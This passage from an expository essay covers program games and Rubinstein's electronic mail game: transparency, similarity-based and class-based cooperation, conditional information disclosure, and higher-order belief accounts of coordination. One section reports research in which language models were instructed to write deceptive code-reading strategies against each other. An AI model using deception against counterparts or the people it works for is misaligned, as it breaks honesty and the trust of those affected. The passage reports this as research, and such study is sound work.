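The single threshold also depends on an open question in logic, which is whether DupocBot can find a short enough proof that DBot or EBot will cooperate with it. The results above assume that it can't. If it can, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels some fully cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency, then vanish and return as t rises. In that case, more transparency would not always make cooperation easier to sustain.

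The thresholds may also be due more to the cautious rule than to a lack of information. At every level above 0, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, even if the beliefs are vague. We could therefore write a blurred match program, which cooperates if the belief it receives is exactly the one its own code produces, and defects otherwise. As long as no other program produces the same belief, two copies would be in equilibrium at every level above 0, for the same reason as two ordinary match programs. The measure t does not reflect this because it covers only the information in one draw from the belief, whereas the programs receive all the probabilities.

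### The doubt that the model leaves out

A cautious DupocBot checks whether the other program would cooperate if it knew exactly which program it faced. In the experiments, both players have the same map, so two copies of a program always receive the same belief and act alike. With different maps, this check can mislead.

Suppose both players submit DupocBot with α at 0.5. Program 1 receives exact information about its opponent, but program 2 always receives a belief that assigns probability 1/8 to each of eight programs. Program 1 proves that program 2 would cooperate if it recognised program 1, and so cooperates. Program 2 would cooperate with only three of the eight programs, a total probability of 0.375, and so defects. Program 1 gets −1 because its proof did not account for the belief program 2 actually received.

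A program that did consider this would defect here, but it wouldn't set off an unravelling like the one in the read-receipt game, where each program was unsure what the other had received. With transparency maps, program 1's code determines what program 2 receives. If each program knows its own code and both maps, it knows the other's belief as well as its own. This is true whenever the programs hold those beliefs, so the beliefs are common knowledge. The programs can be very unsure which code they face, but they have no higher-order uncertainty about each other's beliefs.

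This holds only if the maps themselves are common knowledge. Duclaux and colleagues include them in the definition of the game, so the model can't represent two companies that disagree about how much each can see of the other's system.

### Seeing only how similar the other is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, an agent receives even less information, just one noisy number that measures how different the two players' policies are. In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's agent cooperates if its number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

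If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate, and with our usual payoffs each player gets 2. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so player 1's agent cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's agent 90% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because player 2's agent also cooperates less, which leaves player 1 with 1.9. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose a threshold of 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose the same threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, or for both to always defect.

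If both thresholds are 0.5, an agent that sees 0.2 assigns only a 50% probability to the other agent having seen a number low enough to cooperate. In a global game, private readings like these can lead players towards the risk-dominant action. But players in a global game choose an action after seeing their reading, whereas here the designers choose thresholds in advance, and a lower threshold widens the gap that the other agent sees.

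With a suitable measure of difference, agents can support every outcome that full transparency allows, even if they only ever see a 0 or a 1. The paper also proves that, under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium of a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

Neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, but they seem to need pretraining. The paper describes a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs, two networks took turns learning the best response to each other, and they generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

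### Seeing only what kind of strategy the other has

*Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd 2009) starts from a logical problem with full transparency. If players see each other's strategies before they act, a strategy has to specify an action against every possible strategy. But no set of strategies can contain every such rule. Given any set, we can define a new rule that responds to each strategy in the set by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. This rule differs from every strategy in the set, so the set was incomplete. Program games avoid the problem by allowing only rules that someone can write as a program.

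Wärneryd allows every rule but lets players see only which class the other's strategy belongs to. With two classes, a strategy can be written as two letters, the first for its action against class 1 and the second for its action against class 2. Suppose CC and CD are in class 1, and DC and DD are in class 2. If both players choose CD, they cooperate. A player who switches to CC gets the same payoff. A player who switches to DC or DD moves into class 2, so the other player defects. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to choose CD, although neither can tell whether the other has chosen CD or CC.

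Coarse information is enough here because it reveals how the other player would treat a cooperator. If we instead sort the strategies by their second letter, CC and DC are in class 1, and CD and DD are in class 2. Then whenever both players cooperate, at least one can switch to defecting without leaving their class, so the players never both cooperate in a pure equilibrium.

Both players also need to trust the classification. Wärneryd doubts that this works for people. If players report their own strategies, they have a reason to lie, and if cooperators have a visible mark, defectors with the same mark do better than the cooperators.

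### Revealing private facts on conditions

Programs may also know each other's code but not the facts the code acts on. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack, so country 2 keeps them out. If country 2 is strong but country 1 thinks this unlikely, they go to war.

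The countries can avoid this war if each submits a device that reads the other's device before deciding what to reveal and what to do. Country 2's device can be written to admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits to a peaceful division and no attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold that player to without revealing their private information.

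They also give a version for simulating programs. These programs cooperate outright with a small probability g and, like those of Cooper and colleagues, share random numbers so that the simulations end. A designer who submits a different program can gain at most 1/(1 − g)² − 1 times the game's highest payoff, or about 2% of that payoff when g is 0.01.

Reading a program's code may also reveal the private facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing these facts separately, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that outputs only their devices' decisions.

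These models differ in what they leave uncertain and what they take to be common knowledge:

| What a program receives | What it may not know | What is common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the other program | Which program it faces | The set of programs, the maps and both beliefs |
| A noisy measure of similarity | The other's policy and the number the other agent saw | The measure and the distribution of the noise |
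| The class of the other's strategy | Which member of the class it faces | The classes and which one each player is in |
| The other's code, plus any facts the other reveals | The other's private facts | Both programs and the prior probabilities of the facts |

Only the similarity model leaves an agent unsure what the other has seen, and its threshold policies ignore that doubt.

### When language models write the programs

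Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand strategic code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code.

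In the main experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but makes the other player lose 2. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, each model received its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code while playing. Some models were told just to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

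The deceptive models did not score much better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. But all but 9.9% of the later programs reacted to the opponent's previous program, so the models were still adapting to each other between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many resembled tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated how the three types of model would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of either cooperative or deceptive models were stable, while in the Coin Game the plain score-maximisers took over.

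This is only weak evidence about cooperation through reading code. The programs played ten rounds at each stage, and tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading code. The same problem affects a smaller experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had just cooperated. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so similarity may not explain the result.

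In the published prompts, all models are told that their program can read the opponent's code, but only the deceptive models are also told, in their objective, that the opponent will see theirs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this information from that of the instruction to deceive.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies agents that learn by small adjustments, and also assumes full access. Each player chooses a number, and the player's chance of cooperating rises with that number plus γ times the other player's. With our payoffs, agents that start out cooperating about half the time learn to cooperate more if γ is above 1/3. If player 1's number rises slightly, player 2's chance of cooperating rises by γ times as much as player 1's. Player 2's cooperation adds 3 to player 1's payoff and player 1's own cooperation subtracts 1, so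 the increase benefits player 1 if 3γ is greater than 1. The paper leaves noisy or partial access for later work.

None of these experiments separately varies what agents know about each other's access to code. Tianqi Song and colleagues propose a test of a related question, without any code, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Several language models would work out the colour of a key and open a door together. Some would chat freely, some would have to state their own beliefs, and some would also have to state what the others believe and whether they know that the others know. The proposal gives expected results but no data. All the models would read the same transcript, so every message would be close to a public announcement. Song and colleagues leave unreliable messages, which cause the generals' problem, for later study.

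## Does the unravelling argument describe how agents reason, or should?

Rubinstein did not expect people to behave as his theorem predicts. He asked what you would do if the number on your screen were 17, and found it hard to imagine anyone playing A when messages are reliable and the loss from acting alone is only slightly larger than the gain from coordinating. He suspected that people don't use mathematical induction when they reason, and left it to others to explain what they do instead.

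Lederman (2017) uses the generals to make the same point in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. A general who has risked his messenger's life seventeen times and still doesn't attack will have trouble justifying that decision to his queen.

Much of ordinary life has the same structure as the generals' problem, since people often meet without being sure that their last message arrived. This makes it hard to dismiss attacking as a natural mistake. Lederman thinks a theory can reasonably call a few laboratory decisions irrational, but not everyday coordination. A general can also work out exactly which layer of knowledge is missing after seventeen messages and still attack, on the grounds that any sensible person would attack after so many. This counts against the reply that seventeen messages do create common knowledge, so the fault probably lies in some other assumption of the argument.

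The examples below use a version of the game in which the two states are equally likely. Messages get lost with probability 0.1, as before. In state a, a player who plays B loses 2 whatever the other player does. In state b, each player gains 1 if both play B, but a player who plays B alone loses 2, so B is worthwhile for a player who gives at least a 2/3 probability to the other playing B.

### How one layer of doubt stops the induction

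Player 1 plays A at count 1 because player 2 would play A at count 0. To predict this, player 1 has to be sure that player 2 is rational. Player 2 at count 1 has to be sure that player 1 is sure of this, and each later step of the induction requires one more layer of certainty about the other player's certainty.

Suppose instead that player 1 thinks there is a chance w that player 2 plays B even without receiving a message. At count 1, player 1 then expects B with probability w + (1 − w) × 0.474. When w is about 0.37, this probability reaches 2/3 and player 1 plays B. Player 2, if aware of this, plays B at count 1 too, so the induction cannot continue.

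The doubt can also exist only in one player's beliefs about the other. Suppose player 1 doesn't have the doubt, but player 2 thinks there is a 37% chance that player 1 does. Then player 2 can play B at count 1, and if player 1 knows that, player 1 can play B at count 2.

Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, turned this into a theorem about Rubinstein's original game. If it is common knowledge that player 1 plays A in state a, two rational players can both play B only if their mutual knowledge that the state is b is of a higher order than their mutual knowledge that both are rational. When both counts are 17, their mutual knowledge that the state is b is of order 33, so they can coordinate on B only if their rationality is mutual knowledge of order 32 at most. If their rationality is common knowledge, they cannot both play B at any count.

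This condition isn't always sufficient. In one of Takamiya and Tanaka's examples, player 1 assigns a tiny probability to player 2 being irrational and always playing B. The players' rationality is then not even mutual knowledge of order 1, but the doubt is too small to make B worthwhile, so rational players play A at every count.

How much doubt is enough? Takamiya and Tanaka construct a case in which each player has a type, and a player of type k plays B from count k onwards. Only player 2 can be of type 0, which is irrational because it plays B without having received anything. Each player knows their own type but is usually unsure which of two neighbouring types the other has, much as with the message counts. From their formula, we can calculate how likely the irrational type has to be if messages get lost 10% of the time:

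| Lone loss divided by joint gain | Everyone plays B from count 1 | By count 2 at the latest | By count 3 at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (as in the film game) | 24% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 37% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 41% |

When the ratio is 1.5, a borderline player plays B if the more daring of the other player's two possible types is at least about a third as likely as the more careful one. The careful types can therefore become roughly three times as common at each step up the chain, so the irrational type at the bottom can be very rare. When the ratio is 4, the more daring type must be the likelier of the two at every step. The irrational type must then have a probability of at least 39%, however long the chain is.

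Rubinstein's intuition was about the case where the loss from playing B alone is only slightly larger than the gain from playing it together, which is where his puzzle is easiest to resolve. If the loss is 5% larger and one message in a hundred gets lost, a 3% chance of irrationality is enough to justify playing B from the first message.

But whatever the players' types, it is common knowledge in this construction that each will play B once the count reaches the highest type. Takamiya and Tanaka suggest reading this as a shared practice about how many messages are enough.

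### Players who expect others to reason less

In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) limits how many steps of reasoning each player can carry out. A player at level 0 doesn't reason at all and, in the simplest version, always plays B. All other players expect their opponent to be at a lower level and choose a best reply to that expectation. Level-1 players think they face someone who always plays B, so they play A only at count 0, where the state is certainly or probably a.

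Suppose players at every higher level think the other is exactly one level below them. Each extra level takes the induction one step further. Player 1 at level k plays B only if the count is above k/2, and player 2 only if it is above (k − 1)/2. With 17 on the screen, a player must be at least level 34 to play A. That may explain why hardly anyone would play A at that count, but for every count, players at some level still would.

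The result changes if players also expect to meet people far below their own level. Suppose 20% of people are at level 0, 40% are at level 1, and players know the relative sizes of the groups below them. At level 2, player 1 assigns a probability of 1/3 to the other player being at level 0, just short of the 0.37 needed to play B at count 1. At higher levels this probability is lower, so player 1 plays A at count 1 from level 2 upwards.

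But player 2 at count 1 assigns at least 60% probability to player 1 being at level 0 or 1, and players at those levels play B at that count. Player 2 therefore plays B regardless of their own level. Player 1 then plays B at count 2, and so does everyone at every higher count, including people who could carry out a million steps.

Strzalecki proves that some such count exists whenever players at high levels don't concentrate their beliefs too heavily on the levels just below them. It exists even if some players have no limit on their reasoning, as long as these players make up less than a third of the population and know how common they are. A player's choice therefore depends less on how far the player can reason than on how far the player expects others to. If we raise a player's limit without changing the player's beliefs, the choice stays the same.

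The weak point is the assumption about level-0 players, because if they always play A, everyone else does too. Strzalecki doesn't find this troubling, since both playing A is an equilibrium even when state b is common knowledge. The results still hold if level-0 players are more cautious and play A for the first thousand messages and B after that, or if they choose at random but play B more than two-thirds of the time. But the players all have to be right about what level 0 does, and the model doesn't explain how they come to agree on this.

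### Does rationality require common knowledge of rationality?

Lederman gets a similar result without limiting anyone's reasoning. In his example, each player has two possible types:

| Type | Whom this type expects to face | When this type plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, bold | Certainly the bold player 2 | From count 1, although A would be better there |
| Player 2, bold | The bold player 1 (60%) or the careful one (40%) | From count 1 |
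| Player 1, careful | The bold player 2 (60%) or the careful one (40%) | From count 2 |
| Player 2, careful | Certainly the careful player 1 | From count 2 |

Only the bold player 1 is irrational, since it plays B at count 1 despite an expected payoff of −0.58. The bold player 2 is rational, because a 60% chance of facing the bold player 1 gives B an expected payoff of 0.37 at count 1.

Now suppose that both players are in fact careful, so both are rational and each is certain that the other is. But player 1 thinks that player 2 might suspect player 1 of being irrational. This is enough for both to play B from count 2, even though neither is irrational. By adding more types, we can make the players' rationality mutual knowledge of any finite order and still have them coordinate.

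Lederman concludes that the unravelling argument correctly shows what players would do if their rationality were common knowledge, but that little follows about what rational players must do when it isn't. An agent can be rational without being certain of the laws of physics, so there seems to be no reason why it must be certain that other agents are rational, let alone that their rationality is common knowledge. Lederman compares assuming common knowledge of rationality to treating objects as points in physics, which often gives the right answer but is no reason to think that bridges have no length.

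We could bring the paradox back by stipulating that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Lederman accepts that these generals would not attack. He denies that this is paradoxical, because our intuition is about what it could make sense for somebody to do, and real people don't have such common belief.

This reply shows only that playing B *can* be rational at 17, not that it is. The careful players in the example rely on a 60% chance of meeting a bold one, and the tiny doubt in Takamiya and Tanaka's example was not enough. Whether you should play B at 17 therefore depends on what you have reason to expect from this particular person. In a separate article, Lederman argues that people never have common knowledge or anything close to it, and that they coordinate by relying on what others did in similar situations. Thomason treats objections of this kind as a form of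 scepticism about knowledge, which calls for a philosophical answer rather than a technical one.

### Treating five or more as one case

Perhaps people just stop counting. Suppose player 1 treats all counts of five or more as "plenty". Player 1 then gives a 90% probability to player 2 having reached five as well, compared with 47% for a player 1 who sees a count of exactly five. Player 1 doesn't notice which message was the last, so a missing reply no longer lowers that probability. Both players can then play B from five onwards.

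Dulleck found that much less blurring is enough. With the payoffs used here, suppose only that player 1 can't tell 17 from 18, and that this is common knowledge. On seeing "17 or 18", player 1 thinks there is a 29% chance that player 2 is at 16, instead of 53%. That makes B worthwhile, and the players can coordinate on it at every count from 17 up. Even at a count of 40, where both see the exact number, they can play B because player 1 can't tell 17 from 18.

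The players don't need to have the same categories. Dulleck shows that if both count in blocks, the game unravels only if the blocks are of equal size and overlap in the same regular way as single counts do in the original game. (For other blocks, coordination also requires that the lone loss isn't too much larger than the joint gain.)

But each player needs to know how the other groups the numbers of messages. If "plenty" starts at 5 for player 1 and at 20 for player 2, and each assumes that the other uses the same cut-off, player 1 plays B alone after 10 messages. Dulleck assumes common knowledge, or at least common belief, of the blurring or its probability. So the doubt about how many messages are enough becomes a doubt about how the other player groups them.

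Players who use coarse categories also have a reason to count exactly. A player 1 who can count and sees exactly 5 expects −0.58 from B and would rather play A. If player 2 suspects that player 1 will count, the induction starts again from 5. Coarse categories therefore work best for players who can't tell the counts apart, or who have committed to ignoring the difference. Evolution may not favour coarse categories either. Dulleck reports work by Schipper (2001) in which exact counting and a simplified version that ignores differences between large counts are both evolutionarily stable.

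Some decision theorists argue that an agent should choose its whole policy before it learns anything, and then follow that policy even when the evidence makes another action look better. They call such an agent *updateless*. This sounds like the right remedy for a player who regrets having seen the count, but it doesn't help much here. The table gives the players' average payoffs in state b for several pairs of policies:

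| Player 1 plays B from count | Player 2 plays B from count | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

In each row after the first, one player gains by waiting for one more message than in the row before, even though that player is choosing a whole policy in advance. After two such changes, both players are worse off than at the start. The same incentive exists at every later message count, so two updateless players who take each other's policies as fixed end up always playing A.

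Choosing in advance helps only if one player's choice affects the other's, or is at least evidence about it. Two players who reason alike might each think, "If I ask for one more confirmation, so will the other," and so have a reason not to start. But it is hard to say how strong this connection should be. A player who occasionally tried a higher cut-off and found that the other didn't follow would learn that the two choices were independent.

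### When messages cost something

In Binmore and Samuelson's version of the game, players choose whether to send messages, and sending one lowers their payoff. Such messages are closer to ordinary conversation than automatic ones. According to Dulleck, attention also lowers a player's payoff in this version, and the loss grows with the highest number of messages the player can recognise.

Even a modest payoff penalty for checking confirmations can stop the unravelling at its first step. In the table above, player 1 raises their average payoff from 0.70 to 0.81 by waiting for player 2's confirmation. If checking for it lowers their payoff by more than 0.11, player 1 does better to send the message, ignore any reply and play B. Player 2 knows this, and so plays B whenever the message arrives. On this account, people with 17 confirmations play B because they would never have kept track of so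 many.

Cost alone doesn't select this outcome, though. Binmore and Samuelson found several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore all messages. And if checking for a reply costs only 0.05, player 1 again has a reason to wait for it.

### What people do in the laboratory

Colin Camerer reported an experiment in which people played a version of the electronic mail game several times, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. As Strzalecki describes it, the subjects were more likely to play B the more messages they had exchanged. In the early rounds very few played A, and nobody did after six or more messages. This is roughly what Strzalecki's model predicts, and it supports Rubinstein's guess about 17.

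But the subjects became more cautious as they gained experience. The number of messages they required before playing B rose from round to round, until it passed the maximum that the experiment allowed and coordination broke down. The unravelling argument therefore described experienced players better than beginners. Strzalecki suggests that the subjects may have learned that other people reason further than they had assumed, or that practice may have allowed them to carry the reasoning further themselves.

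This breakdown is more striking because the experiment limited the number of messages, and players who know the limit can coordinate on B in equilibrium. The limit also makes the experiment an imperfect test of Rubinstein's game. Strzalecki notes that people have behaved differently in similar coordination games.

We can't infer from the choices alone why somebody plays B, because a person who can't follow the induction makes the same choice as one who follows it but doubts that the other player does. Lederman points out that models with limited levels of reasoning fit laboratory behaviour better than models with common knowledge of rationality. He regards this as only suggestive, since other explanations remain possible.

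Thomas and colleagues (2014), among others, have argued from experiments that common knowledge influences whether people coordinate. Lederman replies that their results fit a simpler explanation, that people respond to information being public in the everyday sense. We can recognise an announcement as public without having infinitely many layers of knowledge about it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give people public information without common knowledge, or the reverse, and Lederman knows of none that does.

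### When the other's reasoning can be read

Several of the explanations above depend on the fact that the human subjects could only guess how their partners reasoned. Programs that read each other's code have much less to guess. When a cautious program learns from a receipt that the other has read its code, it also learns that the other knows its rule. Its knowledge that the codes have been read therefore can't extend to more levels than its knowledge of how each side reasons. Takamiya and Tanaka's players needed it to do so in order to coordinate, though their theorem doesn't strictly cover the read-receipt game. Transparency can thus hurt two cautious programs by removing the doubt that might have stopped the induction.

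Readable code can also remove the need for a prior convention about where "plenty" begins, which people would otherwise have to guess. Suppose program 1's code treats all counts of five or more as one case, and program 2 can see this. Program 1 then assigns a 90% probability to program 2 having reached five, so both can cooperate from five on, even if program 1 requires a probability of 0.9. (Both always defecting is still self-consistent, as before.) A designer who wanted program 1 to look at the exact count would have to change the text that program 2 reads, whereas a person can decide to look without leaving a trace.

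Camerer's subjects may have coordinated less as they learned more about how others reason. Two cautious programs without such a category would coordinate as little in the first round as those subjects did in the last, because each can read the other's rule before play begins.
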